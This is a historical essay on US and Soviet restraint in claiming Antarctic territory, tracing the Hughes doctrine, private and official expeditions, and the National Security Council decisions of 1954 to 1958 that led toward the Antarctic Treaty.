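# Why leading powers declined to claim Antarctica and the Moon, and whether a leader in AI would do the same in space

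## Claiming, reserving and renouncing territory

Between 1908 and 1942, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims, although by 1958 they ran the two largest programmes on the continent. Both then signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which let them keep whatever rights they had there. They also signed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which they gave up any claim to the Moon more than two years before anyone landed there.

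The Soviet Union and the United States both had the means to take territory in Antarctica. The Soviet Union built its stations on land that Australia claimed, and Wilson, in *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic*, reports that the Australians knew they could not remove them alone. The claimant countries openly wanted the United States to claim the one large sector still free. Any explanation must account for why two states able to take territory did not, and why they kept the option of doing so in Antarctica but gave it up on the Moon.

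### The terms

A territorial claim is a state's formal announcement that an area is under its sovereignty. Chile made one on 6 November 1940, when its president decreed that all Antarctic land and ice between 53° and 90° west, discovered or undiscovered, was Chilean.

A basis of claim is a set of acts, such as discovery, mapping or occupation, that a state could cite if it later made a claim. Argentina took over a Scottish weather station on Laurie Island, in the South Orkneys, in February 1904 and kept it staffed from then on. In 1925, during a quarrel over a radio licence, it first told Britain that the station stood on Argentine soil. Until then, Argentina had a basis of claim but no open claim.

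A reservation of rights is a statement that a state has made no claim but gives up none of the rights it may have. Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, dates the first American reservation for Antarctica to February 1934. The British ambassador had complained that American explorers were running a post office and a radio station without permission in territory that New Zealand administered. The State Department thanked New Zealand for its help, did not address the complaint, and reserved "all rights which the United States or its citizens may have".

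Non-recognition is a state's refusal to accept another state's claim as valid. In January 1939, for example, the American ambassador in Paris responded to a French decree on Adélie Land by telling France that the United States could not admit that sovereignty "accrues from mere discovery".

Renunciation is a binding promise not to claim an area, and the Outer Space Treaty is the main example here. A state does not renounce territory by staying silent, though it might by making a badly chosen claim. Wilson points out that if the United States had claimed only the unclaimed sector of Antarctica, it would have appeared to give up its rights on the rest of the continent.

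Discovery alone carries little weight in international law. Roach (2011), in *International legal rules for deciding sovereignty disputes*, takes the modern rule from a 1998 arbitration between Eritrea and Yemen. To establish sovereignty, a state must intentionally display power and authority over the territory by exercising jurisdiction and state functions, continuously and peacefully. The tribunal added that how continuous and peaceful this display must be should depend on the nature of the territory and the size of its population, if any. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Island of Palmas (or Miangas)*, a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over a Pacific island, the arbitrator also gave discovery limited weight.

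The leading case on how much activity a state needs to hold land where almost nobody can live is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933). The judges upheld Denmark's title against Norway because Denmark had shown the intention to act as sovereign and some exercise of authority. Janice Cavell, of the historical section of Canada's foreign ministry, notes that writers often cite the case for the principle that a state needs relatively little activity to hold polar land.

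The United States applied a stricter test. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes held in 1924 that discovery, even with a formal taking of possession, does not support a valid claim unless "actual settlement" follows. State Department officials were still applying a strict test in May 1957, in papers that Boggs (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*, sent to the planners of the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy. They wrote that none of the seven claimants had established the permanent occupation and control that the law normally required. A Soviet claim might therefore have the same legal standing as the existing ones, and by the same reasoning, any other new claim would have been about as strong.

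### Antarctica in the mid-1950s

Britain began the division of Antarctica in 1908 with letters patent, a formal act of the Crown, covering Graham Land and several island groups. It redrew the limits in 1917 because the first version, read literally, included part of the South American mainland. Britain also assigned sectors to New Zealand and Australia, according to the Norwegian Polar Institute's *Did you know that seven countries have claims in Antarctica?* (2011). France claimed a sector too.

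In January 1939 Norway claimed Dronning Maud Land, an area seven times its own size, to secure the right to hunt whales in the Southern Ocean. Five days later, a German expedition made its first survey flight there. Chile and Argentina made their own Antarctic claims in 1940 and 1942.

Most of the claims are wedge-shaped sectors whose sides are lines of longitude that meet at the South Pole. The idea came from the Arctic, where the Canadian senator Pascal Poirier had argued that a country with territory extending towards the pole has a right to all the land up to it. *Claims of Antarctica*, a reference page from Statoids, gives the following boundaries, going east from the unclaimed sector.

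| Longitude | Claimed by |
|---|---|
| 150° W to 90° W | Nobody |
| 90° W to 80° W | Chile |
| 80° W to 74° W | Chile, United Kingdom |
| 74° W to 53° W | Chile, United Kingdom, Argentina |
| 53° W to 25° W | United Kingdom, Argentina |
| 25° W to 20° W | United Kingdom |
| 20° W to 45° E | Norway |
| 45° E to 136° E | Australia |
| 136° E to 142° E | France |
| 142° E to 160° E | Australia |
| 160° E to 150° W | New Zealand |

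Most of the unclaimed sector is Marie Byrd Land, a plateau that is very hard to reach. It covers 1.61 million square kilometres, which makes it the largest unclaimed region in the world according to the magazine Geographical. Norway claims one small island off the coast, Peter I Island, but none of the mainland there. The State Department also counted the interior behind Norway's coastal claim as unclaimed, but the arguments of the 1950s were mainly about the sector between 90° and 150° west.

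Britain, Argentina and Chile have overlapping claims to the Antarctic Peninsula, the warmest and most accessible part of the continent, some 700 miles from South America. The British call it Graham Land, the Argentines Tierra San Martín and the Chileans Tierra O'Higgins. Britain based its claim on early discoveries and long administration. The United Kingdom (1955), in its application to the International Court of Justice against Argentina, dated its titles to 1775–1843 at the latest. Chile cited a Spanish royal grant of 1539 and the undersea ridge that joins the Peninsula to the Andes. Argentina's best argument was its weather station on Laurie Island.

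The quarrel occasionally came close to violence. Muntean mentions an incident at Hope Bay in 1952, when Argentine soldiers fired over the heads of a British party unloading supplies, and another on Deception Island in 1953, after which Britain dismantled Argentine and Chilean installations. Wilson describes milder relations, with rival bases a few miles apart exchanging formal protests but also playing football, and the three governments assuring each other every year that they saw no need to send warships south of 60°. Britain took Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice in May 1955. Chile replied that the application was unfounded, according to the court's *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Argentina)*, and neither country would accept the court's jurisdiction. Britain, Argentina and Chile were all friendly to the United States, so an American claim on the Peninsula would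 have set it against three partners.

The two strongest powers took no part in this division and held almost the same position. The United States made no claim, recognised none and reserved all its rights. The Soviet Union stated its position in notes to Norway in 1939 and to seven governments in 1950. According to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), Moscow refused in these notes to recognise any claim, reserved its rights and demanded a part in any settlement, arguing that the Russian admiral Bellingshausen had discovered the continent in 1820. Both governments had grounds for a claim. American officials thought theirs covered the unclaimed sector and parts of several claimed ones. They called the Soviet case from Bellingshausen's voyage "tenuous", but conceded that two years of recent Soviet activity had given Moscow grounds that the Western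 powers might find hard to refute.

That activity was part of the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a worldwide programme of coordinated scientific observation that ran for eighteen months in 1957 and 1958. The International Council of Scientific Unions had agreed in 1951 to sponsor it, after smaller efforts in 1882–83 and 1932–33, and scientists hoped to study global weather, cosmic rays and the aurora. Most delegates expected only countries already active in Antarctica to build stations there. At a planning meeting in Paris in 1955, the Soviet delegate astonished them with an ambitious programme that might include a station at the South Pole. The American delegate replied that the United States already had plans for the Pole, and the Soviet side settled for the South Geomagnetic Pole, inside the sector that Australia claimed. Twelve countries took part in the Antarctic work: the seven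 claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. The Americans built stations in sectors claimed by New Zealand, Australia, Britain and Argentina, deep in the unclaimed sector, and at the South Pole, where the sectors meet. The work was supposed to have no political implications, but every new station was also a possible basis for a territorial claim.

### Possible explanations

Historians and officials have offered many reasons for the restraint of the two powers, and seven of them are worth testing against the cases.

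- The territory was worth little; the State Department officials who drafted the 1957 policy paper saw "little or no present economic value" in Antarctica.
- Holding it cost too much, a worry that President Eisenhower raised in January 1956 when, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he asked what the country would get in return for the expense of substantiating a claim.
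- Waiting kept the option open, because a state that had reserved its rights could still claim once it knew what the ice covered.
- A claim would provoke rivals or offend allies, for instance by drawing a Soviet counterclaim or by cutting across the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile.
- A say over the whole was worth more than title to a part, since an international regime could guarantee access to the entire continent.
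- Norms or reputation forbade it, because a claim would have looked like imperialism or broken with principles that the government had stated in public.
- The government could not decide: in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), a senior diplomat, Robert Murphy, warns that a Soviet claim would find the United States "undecided as to what areas it should or could claim".

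Several of these explanations may be true together, but they do not all predict the same behaviour. Low value alone cannot explain why the superpowers made no claims in Antarctica, since seven other governments thought it worth claiming, some of them far poorer than the United States. Something must also have set the superpowers apart, such as wider interests elsewhere or the ability to work across the continent without owning any of it. A government that only wanted to keep its option open would reserve its rights and refuse to renounce them. This explanation fits Antarctica well but fits the Moon poorly, because the superpowers renounced the right to claim territory there.

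If officials held back for fear of provoking a rival, they should have become more willing to claim territory once the rival seemed about to act anyway. If they were undecided, the files should contain drafts that postpone the decision. Reputation is the hardest of the seven explanations to test, because a government that holds back to save money will readily say it is acting on principle. Officials' secret communications with each other are better evidence on this point than their public statements.

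## The American claim that was prepared and postponed, 1924 to 1957

### The Hughes doctrine

Charles Evans Hughes set out the first American policy on polar territory in the spring of 1924, in a letter about the Arctic. In February the Norwegian minister in Washington, Helmer Bryn, had written to Hughes to correct an American newspaper report that the United States could claim any new land the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen found on his coming Arctic expedition. Bryn said that Amundsen would take possession of all such land for the king of Norway.

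Hughes replied on 2 April, according to the University of Tasmania's catalogue entry for the letter, *United States note to Norway concerning rights to Arctic lands* (1924). He argued that claims in earlier centuries had rested on a discoverer's acts followed by occupation or settlement, sometimes long afterwards. Because the polar climate ruled out settlement, he concluded, Amundsen could not establish sovereignty by taking possession of what he found. Muntean writes that both governments understood this to cover the Antarctic too. Norway returned to the question on 12 November (University of Tasmania, *Norwegian note to the United States concerning the effect of taking possession*, 1924), but the United States has never withdrawn Hughes's rule.

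In May Hughes applied the same rule, which historians call the Hughes doctrine, to American discoveries. A citizen named Anson Prescott had asked whether the United States claimed the Antarctic coast that Lieutenant Charles Wilkes of the navy had explored in 1840. Wilkes had sailed some 1,500 miles along it and concluded that Antarctica was a continent, which gave the United States one of its best arguments for a title. Hughes answered with his test of "actual settlement". According to Reynolds's *History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (1963), he added that neither American nor foreign explorers had gone on to settle any part of the continent.

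The State Department had given the poles little thought before then. It had let Russia's Arctic claims of 1916 and Britain's Antarctic letters patent of 1917 pass without protesting or reserving its rights. Kikkert (2015), in *Grasping for the Ends of the Earth*, traces the change to a dispute over Wrangel Island, 140 kilometres off Siberia. An American naval expedition had claimed the island in 1881, and Russia annexed it in 1916. In September 1921 the explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson sent a private party that raised the British flag there, and in May 1922 the Canadian prime minister called the island "the property of this country". Officials in Washington then had to work out whether the United States still had any rights to the island. The department's lawyers thought it probably did not, because it had not objected to Russia's claim in 1916.

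Until this affair, Kikkert writes, officials had only a vague notion that the polar regions were open to American interests, apart from Spitsbergen and Greenland, where the United States had recognised the titles of Norway and Denmark. Hughes gave the notion a legal form. His doctrine can be read as a polar "open door", after the policy of about 1900 in which Washington asked the powers in China to keep trade in their spheres open to all. Under the doctrine, nobody could own ice that could not be settled, so no government could require an American explorer to apply for a permit. This suited the United States, which had many explorers and no claims of its own in the south, but it also meant that the country could not base a claim on Wilkes's discoveries.

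Washington kept to the rule for the next ten years. Before Richard Byrd, a naval officer, made the first flight over the South Pole in 1929, the American consul general in Wellington told New Zealand that Byrd's expedition was private and purely scientific. The State Department gave Byrd no secret authority to claim land, and President Hoover congratulated him afterwards without claiming any. In 1933 President Roosevelt wrote to Byrd about the scientific work of his next expedition and asked him to send a letter from his base, Little America, for the president's stamp collection. Muntean considers this unusually consistent for a government, but consistency was easy because no senior official wanted the land yet.

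### Private claims and official expeditions

The reservation of rights that the State Department sent to Britain in February 1934 was hard to reconcile with the doctrine. If explorers gained nothing for their country by discovering land, it is unclear what rights the United States had to reserve, and the department never specified them. In another note that November, it refused to admit that sovereignty follows from discovery "unaccompanied by occupancy and use". This standard was looser than "actual settlement", and a government could perhaps meet it with a staffed base. From then on, American diplomats repeated the reservation whenever the subject came up. In January 1939, for instance, they sent it to Britain, France, Australia and New Zealand, which had made an agreement on flying over the Antarctic, and to Norway after its decree on Dronning Maud Land.

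Private citizens meanwhile made claims that the government could later adopt or disown. The most active was Lincoln Ellsworth, an explorer whose family had made a fortune in coal and steel. In November 1935 he took off from Dundee Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, and made the first flight across the continent, covering 2,300 miles with four stops and landing 14 miles short of Little America. In 1936 Congress and Roosevelt awarded him a gold medal for claiming about 350,000 square miles on behalf of the United States, between 80° west, where the British sector ended, and 120° west. The citation called the area "the last unclaimed territory in the world". The government took no steps to make Ellsworth's claim official.

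Two years later Secretary of State Cordell Hull went further, but in private. Ellsworth was about to sail south again, with a Canadian pilot and a mostly Norwegian crew. A Mr Ulmer, who discussed the plans with the State Department, hinted that Ellsworth would probably go wherever the department thought an American claim most useful. Officials declined to suggest areas because the expedition was private, but they instructed their representative in Cape Town to tell Ellsworth "in strict confidence" that it seemed appropriate for him to assert claims as an American citizen. Hull's advice, which he refused to give Ellsworth in writing, covered all undiscovered land that Ellsworth explored, photographed or mapped, even inside another country's sector.

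Ellsworth followed the advice. In January 1939 he flew over what is now called the American Highland, inland of the coast that Australia claimed, and claimed 80,000 square miles. Hull then told reporters that he was not yet ready to comment, according to *Antarctic Claims of U.S*, a Washington cable in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. The correspondent explained that officials would need to study the matter at length before they could describe the American attitude.

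That study was already under way. A State Department report to Roosevelt in the same month gave five reasons to consider claims at both poles: the growth of flying across the Arctic; reports of valuable minerals and fuel in the Antarctic; the strategic interest of the War and Navy Departments; efforts by seven other governments to strengthen their polar claims; and the German and Japanese embassies' interest in press stories about an American claim. The resource argument rested only on reports, but the department was now recommending that the president seriously consider making claims, which Hughes had ruled out.

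By April the government was planning an official expedition. An unnamed member of the government said the aim was to "fasten down" American claims to the region's resources before the international conference that would have to settle the matter sooner or later, according to a cable in Papers Past's *Antarctic Resources*. The expedition became the United States Antarctic Service, which Byrd led from 1939 to 1941. Reynolds puts one of its bases on the Ross Ice Shelf and the other about 1,700 miles away at Marguerite Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula. Both were in sectors that other countries claimed, on either side of the unclaimed one. The staff studied geology, meteorology and biology, but this was also the first time the government itself had kept people on the continent. The Second World War ended the work.

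The navy returned in the southern summer of 1946–47 with Operation Highjump, its largest expedition. Muntean, drawing on navy papers from 1947, writes that it was meant to train men and test equipment in the cold, and to consolidate and extend American sovereignty in Antarctica. Washington kept the sovereignty aim quiet. In a public gesture, Byrd flew to the South Pole and dropped a cardboard box containing the flags of all United Nations members. A year later, in Operation Windmill, two ships carried helicopters around much of the coast. Their crews fixed exact positions on the ground so that mapmakers could use the aerial photographs, which made the photographs a better basis for a claim.

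By then Americans had claimed large parts of the continent, both privately and on official expeditions. An internal government paper of 1947 acknowledged this, but stressed that the United States had "never officially asserted a claim". Muntean sees no break in policy, because officials never disavowed Hughes's rule. The rule remained in the diplomatic notes, but it no longer described what the government was doing. Hull had told Ellsworth to claim land that he would only see from the air, the kind of claim Hughes had rejected in Amundsen's case.

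### The offer of 1948

In the late 1940s the quarrel on the Antarctic Peninsula grew worse, and Britain sent two warships there to demonstrate its authority. In January 1948 the State Department suggested to Britain that the claimants and the United States agree on some international arrangement for the continent. According to Reynolds, who worked in the department and later lectured on this history, Britain objected that the parties would first have to settle the existing claims and that any scheme would have to leave out Deception Island, near the main passage into the Peninsula's waters. Britain was also unsure how to respond to Soviet interest, though Reynolds doubts that Moscow had expressed much by then.

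The Americans then drafted a trusteeship, in which one or more states administer a territory under United Nations supervision. Trusteeships were meant to help peoples develop, but the State Department's lawyers found nothing in the UN Charter against using one for uninhabited land. Britain preferred a condominium, in which states share sovereignty, so the Americans changed their plan again. On 9 August they sent all seven claimants a draft under which the seven and the United States would merge their claims south of 60° and perhaps set up a joint commission. The papers that Boggs circulated in 1957 include a summary of the replies.

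| Government | Reply to the American draft of August 1948 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, New Zealand | Accepted it as a basis for discussion |
| Australia, Argentina | Rejected it on grounds of sovereignty |
| Chile | Rejected it on grounds of sovereignty, and as inconsistent with the inter-American defence treaty |
| France | Favoured an international scheme in which no country surrendered its own sovereignty |
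| Norway | Considered international administration unnecessary |

Norway delivered its refusal on 15 November. Diplomats in Washington said it preferred to look after its own interests in the area, which the press described as whaling bases, according to Papers Past's *Rejection by Norway*. Belgium and South Africa asked to take part in any further talks.

Under the American offer, the United States would first have claimed the areas where it had the best rights, so that it stood on an equal footing with the other seven governments, and then added those areas to the common pool. The bargain favored the United States, which would have gained a share in the whole continent by giving up sole title to land it had not yet claimed, while the other governments would have shared land they already considered theirs.

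Chile responded by proposing a standstill agreement instead, also known as the Escudero declaration. Each country, including the United States, would have a claim and would recognise the others' claims. They would then set ownership aside for five to ten years and let one another's scientists travel and work throughout Antarctica. American officials redrafted this plan many times until 1955, with more urgency after the shooting at Hope Bay in 1952 and the removal of the huts on Deception Island in 1953. The governments never agreed on a text. Under both the Chilean and the American plan, the United States would have become the eighth claimant.

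### The National Security Council, 1954 to 1956

The National Security Council discussed Antarctica on 15 July 1954 and issued a statement of policy the next day, according to the list of papers in the State Department's *United States policy with regard to Antarctica*. The United States would make no formal claim for the time being, but would reserve all its rights and reassert them "at an appropriate later time". The broader objective was to keep Antarctica under the control of the United States and friendly powers and to exclude "our most probable enemies".

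According to Reynolds, officials were eager to assert American rights from 1954 to 1956, at least among themselves, though he admits that they talked about this more than they acted on it. In public they were still cautious. In June 1955 the State Department invited the seven claimants to send observers with the coming American expedition, but made clear that the invitation did not imply recognition of their claims, as Papers Past's *U.S. Expedition to Antarctic* reports.

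The Council's planners raised the question of a formal claim again for the meeting of 12 January 1956. A naval officer was explaining the different claims on a map when Eisenhower interrupted to ask for the geophysical expert, Alan Waterman, who headed the National Science Foundation. Eisenhower asked him what a claim would bring for its cost. According to the State Department minutes, Waterman said that very little was known about economic resources, though the weather data would be very valuable. Eisenhower replied that even if someone found minerals, the cost of extracting them would make their value highly doubtful.

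Secretary of State John Foster Dulles added that a claim would bring "a good many difficulties and problems"; the published minutes omit what he said next. Dillon Anderson, an aide, pointed out that the planners had considered both making a claim and merely reserving rights. Eisenhower replied that before buying a horse he wanted to know what he would do with it besides feed it. He reminded the meeting that they had just been discussing how to balance the budget.

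Admiral Donald Duncan, the navy's second-ranking officer, then explained that the programme was so expensive because the policy gave no clear objectives and "no one knew precisely what would be required" to establish a claim. The United States had rejected discovery as a basis for title in 1924 and had never decided how much occupation was enough, so the navy could not tell which flights, maps and stations it needed.

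Eisenhower wanted to reserve every claim the United States might make, give the scientists what they needed for the IGY, and do nothing more. He refused to pay for reconnaissance beyond the needs of science. Duncan agreed and suggested postponing the decision on a claim until the IGY work had shown what resources there were. Eisenhower also asked Dulles to sound out friendly countries about a condominium. The Council amended the policy to support a programme "for scientific purposes only", but the programme included permanent stations, which under American legal doctrine were the best basis for a claim.

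In the released part of these minutes, nobody objects to a claim on principle. Eisenhower objected because he could see what a claim would cost but not how it would benefit the United States. He also took care to keep the option of claiming later, so both concerns led him to wait. Waiting still carried risks. The CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expansion in Antarctica to the US Position* warned that a planned Soviet station in the unclaimed sector would challenge American primacy there for the first time. Soviet surveys and maps would weaken the American case if Washington later decided to claim the sector.

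### "Not whether to assert a claim but when"

In May 1957, State Department officials drafted a policy paper that went well beyond the policy of 1954. They thought it desirable "on balance" for the United States to claim parts of Antarctica whatever the Soviet Union did, and to be ready to recognise its friends' claims. They wrote that the "immediate question is not whether to assert a claim but when."

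The drafters aimed to announce the claim on 1 January 1959, the day after the IGY ended. Scientists and intelligence officials generally agreed that an earlier announcement might damage cooperation among the countries working in Antarctica, including the Soviet Union. The drafters still wanted the United States to be ready to publish its claim at once if Moscow made one first or the United Nations seemed about to act on Antarctica. India had tried in 1956 to have the General Assembly discuss the continent, and the department expected it to try again.

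The drafters were less certain about what to claim. They set out four possibilities:

- The United States could claim the unclaimed sector and the unclaimed interior behind Norway's coast, and reserve its rights elsewhere. With the existing claims this would complete the circle, and the United States and seven allied governments would have formally claimed the entire continent.
- Where an American claim overlapped with an ally's, for instance Chile's or Argentina's, the two countries could administer the disputed area together.
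- The United States could claim its share and offer to merge it with the others in a condominium, as in 1948. Officials expected Chile and Argentina to resist strenuously.
- It could do the same under a UN trusteeship, which needed a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. The Soviet Union might gather enough votes to block it.

Officials were still far from a decision. They wrote that the United States was reluctant to claim anything until it could determine "more precisely all the areas" it might want, and they argued for a condominium partly because it would let the country put off that choice. They also doubted that an American claim would remove the Soviet stations, and thought it might even prompt a Soviet claim. They expected it to give the United States a stronger legal position for opposing Soviet claims and supporting Australia.

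They had nevertheless begun to plan the practical details. Polar stations needed two years of supplies in reserve, in case a relief ship failed to get through. If the United States was to make a claim by January 1959, that year's expedition would have to carry extra stores for every station staying open. The drafters expected American activity to continue "for a long time to come", but they left the name of the agency in charge blank.

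The National Security Council took up the revised paper, NSC 5715, on 26 June 1957. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), most of the discussion was about money. Dulles thought the United States need not spend more on Antarctic science than it wished to, because it already had "a sufficiently good basis" for its claims. Eisenhower thought the country would probably need no permanent stations after 1958. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, complained about the expense to his department while budgets were tight. Percival Brundage, the budget director, considered it "a very bad time" to stake out claims.

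Robert Cutler, who presented the paper, answered these objections by quoting paragraph 19. Under it, the United States would announce no claim until IGY considerations were no longer a major factor. Then, after another Council review, it would announce "the total definitive U.S. claim". The Council adopted the paper after deleting some footnotes, including those to paragraph 19. Eisenhower approved it as NSC 5715/1 and restricted it to officials with a strict need to know.

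The adopted policy replaced the May draft's target date with a condition that officials could interpret as they liked, since someone could always argue that the IGY still mattered. It also required a further review before anyone announced the claim. Those who wanted a claim could say that the president had approved one, while Wilson and Brundage would have another chance to stop it.

The Council also agreed to consider replacing permanent stations with occasional expeditions after the IGY. This would save money but weaken the claim the United States was planning to make. Hughes had demanded settlement, and the department had concluded in its papers that May that none of the seven claimants had met this requirement. Dulles may not have seen a contradiction between planning a claim and reducing occupation, as he believed that past exploration was enough. If so, he was using a standard that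 his department had refused to accept from Norway, France and Britain.

Officials acted on the policy in October by holding secret talks with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. According to a State Department record, Ambassador Paul Daniels, Dulles's new adviser on Antarctica, told colleagues in 1958 that the directives were to claim the unclaimed areas, reserve American rights elsewhere and consider an international regime with the other claimants. The directives still included a claim, but a narrower one than the "total definitive" claim that Cutler had read out. The government had apparently still not settled how much of the continent to claim.

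Historians disagree about how to interpret these decades. Muntean regards the plans for a claim as a "dalliance" within a policy that lasted a century. *A 'sort' of self-denial*, an article on the 1950s, is more critical. It argues that officials trapped themselves by repeating Hughes's position and gave up a claim that many of them thought more important than the treaty they eventually got. Neither reading fully fits the record of 1957. Officials had secretly approved a claim, which was more than a dalliance. But the State Department's drafters worried about the IGY, Chile and Argentina, and a Soviet counterclaim, and did not treat the Hughes doctrine as an obstacle. Officials in the Council worried about the budget.

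The record shows that American restraint until then was mainly a matter of timing. The plan to announce a claim at once if Moscow moved first suggests that the government was holding back because of a rival, not because it thought a claim would be wrong. In the summer of 1957, official American policy was still to claim part of Antarctica after the IGY, and that changed only when Eisenhower chose to seek a treaty instead in 1958.

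## How the United States chose a treaty over a claim, 1958 to 1961

At the start of 1958, American officials still had instructions to claim part of Antarctica. In March the National Security Council dropped the planned claim and adopted a plan for an international regime. In December 1959 the United States signed a treaty that barred all its parties, including the Soviet Union, from making new claims.

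### Two meetings in January 1958

On 10 January Ambassador Daniels went over the policy with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. According to the State Department minutes, he raised questions the government had yet to decide: whether there should be an international regime for Antarctica at all, whether the Soviet Union would be easier to control inside it or outside, whether Japan should take part, and when the United States could announce its position without disturbing the International Geophysical Year.

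Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, worried that the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot" at McMurdo Sound, where the navy was spending heavily on a base in the sector that New Zealand claimed. He argued that unless the United States soon claimed specific areas, a single unfriendly government could wreck any settlement among many countries. He suggested that Australia, New Zealand and the United States jointly assert sovereignty over everything that each of them claimed, even though the United States had made no claim.

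Daniels answered that an international regime would avoid the sovereignty question and guarantee access to the whole continent. He explained that the United States had made no direct claim at McMurdo because of New Zealand's claim there, but that it kept every right its activities there had given it. Robert Murphy, the senior diplomat present, compared this to a joint tenancy. The meeting ended with general agreement that the problem needed urgent study.

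The two sides met again two weeks later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Chiefs now wanted the United States to be ready to assert claims because the Soviet Union might well make one. Murphy said this seemed to be a change of position. He did not object to being ready, but he preferred to reserve American rights for the time being. Daniels then replied to the Chiefs on four subjects.

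- **The area to claim.** A very broad claim would cause needless conflict with friendly countries, and the trouble would outweigh the benefit.
- **The Soviet Union.** The Soviets would probably keep their bases whatever happened. A regime that included them would give other countries a way to observe and control what they did, while leaving them out would probably make them redouble their efforts.
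- **The IGY.** A claim during the scientific year would bring politics into it and might lead the UN General Assembly to take up Antarctica, which Daniels wanted to avoid.
- **Demilitarisation.** Neither the Soviet Union nor anyone else could use its bases for military operations, but the American navy could go on supplying the scientists as before.

Burke was unconvinced. He said the United States kept its agreements and the Soviets did not. He wanted to claim every area to which the United States had any legitimate title, even if it never pressed all the claims, and he expected Moscow to announce a claim of its own once it heard about the American talks with other governments. General White of the air force suggested applying the Monroe Doctrine, the old American warning to European powers to stay out of the Western Hemisphere. Daniels pointed out that much of Antarctica is in the Eastern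 Hemisphere. White also noted that much of the land was shifting ice, which would make a claim harder to mark out. When a Defense Department official, Sprague, asked whether the Chiefs opposed internationalisation, Twining replied that they were flexible but did oppose it.

Daniels also described an alternative that officials were considering, in which the United States would at once propose an international regime, reaffirm all its rights and invite the interested governments to a meeting. If the meeting failed, the country would still have restated its rights and gained some credit for trying. This strengthened Daniels's case, because the United States could claim land later if the meeting failed, whereas a claim would be hard to withdraw once it had offended Chile or provoked Moscow. Burke and Daniels had the same aim, which Sprague described as finding the arrangement under which the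 United States would "come out best" against the Soviet Union.

### The Council's decision of 6 March

The new policy paper, NSC 5804, reached the Council on 6 March. Daniels had largely worked it out himself, consulting other agencies and some of the claimant governments. The Joint Chiefs opposed the paper, according to the memorandum of the discussion (National Security Council, 1958). They wanted the Soviet Union to have no voice in running Antarctica and the United States to claim the unclaimed sector, and parts of other countries' sectors, as soon as possible.

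Dulles told the Council that he had started the review with the same two wishes. He now thought that the other countries would not support excluding the Soviet Union, and he saw no way to push it out of Antarctica "without resort to force". He also thought that a wide American claim would immediately set off conflicting claims and probably do little for American aims. He now cared most about keeping the continent free of military bases. The Australians were worried about bases, and he thought the United States should be too, mainly because of the threat they could pose in twenty years or more.

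Burke, who was standing in for Twining, repeated that dealings with the Russians had gone badly. He feared that Moscow would turn the proposal into propaganda and suggest the same kind of administration for other parts of the world. He also thought the Soviet claim very weak, since Bellingshausen had sailed around the continent but never landed. Eisenhower told him that he had not dealt with Dulles's point that only force could remove the Soviets if they set up a base and stayed. Burke answered that he doubted bases in the Antarctic were practicable. This weakened his own case, because if nobody could use Antarctica militarily, there was less to fear from the Soviets being there.

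Donald Quarles, the acting Secretary of Defense, took a position between the two. He said everyone wanted to keep the Soviets out but agreed that it could not be done. He wanted the United States to prepare its claims so that it could proclaim them at any time, even if it never did, and he heard no objection. He also doubted that Moscow would accept the American terms, and if it refused, the Chiefs would have nothing to worry about. He worried most about enforcement, which he expected to be expensive and to fall largely on the United States. Dulles replied that any such expense was perhaps 25 years away. He compared Antarctica to Alaska, which nobody had thought much of when the United States bought it.

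The Council adopted the paper with a footnote that allowed the United States to leave parts of Antarctica out of the joint administration. Dulles had asked for this flexibility because he expected Chile and Argentina to be the hardest to persuade, and thought the United States might have to exclude the tip of the Peninsula. Eisenhower approved the policy as NSC 5804/1. Muntean quotes its objectives, none of which involves American territory: no military use, freedom of research, access for citizens of all countries, the same rules for everyone on any future resource development, joint administration by the countries directly concerned, and some link with the United Nations.

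On the same day, the Council heard a first report on space exploration. Herbert York, one of the scientists, estimated that developing the rocket needed to get a man to the Moon would cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Nobody in the released minutes compares space with Antarctica.

The deciding argument against a claim was that it probably would not remove the Soviet stations. The State Department's drafters had raised this doubt in May 1957 but recommended a claim anyway. In March 1958 Dulles treated it as a reason not to claim. By then, officials expected the Soviets to stay after the IGY. Muntean takes the new policy's reference to "recent technological advances and increased Soviet activity" to mean Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957. He may be right, but in the Antarctic part of the March discussion the speakers were concerned with Soviet bases, and nobody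 mentioned satellites.

### The invitation to eleven governments

On 2 May 1958 the United States sent notes to the other eleven countries working in Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year, including the Soviet Union. In his *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* the next day, Eisenhower (1958) proposed that the continent be open to all nations for scientific and other peaceful activities, under joint administrative arrangements.

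Choosing the guests on this basis allowed the United States to include the Soviet Union without conceding that the Soviets had any title to land, and to leave out India, whose attempts to bring Antarctica before the United Nations had worried Eisenhower. New Zealand had already advised Washington that a conference could not succeed without the Soviets. According to Muntean, the Joint Chiefs still had concerns about inviting them, but the State Department argued that they were already in Antarctica. In the words of the American records, "Failure to invite them would not cause them to leave."

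The note also asserted American rights. Reynolds called it the strongest such assertion in many years and credited Daniels with most of the drafting. Daniels seems to have had unusual freedom. Reynolds says that Daniels wrote his own instructions when he took up his post in 1957, had Dulles approve them and then carried them out.

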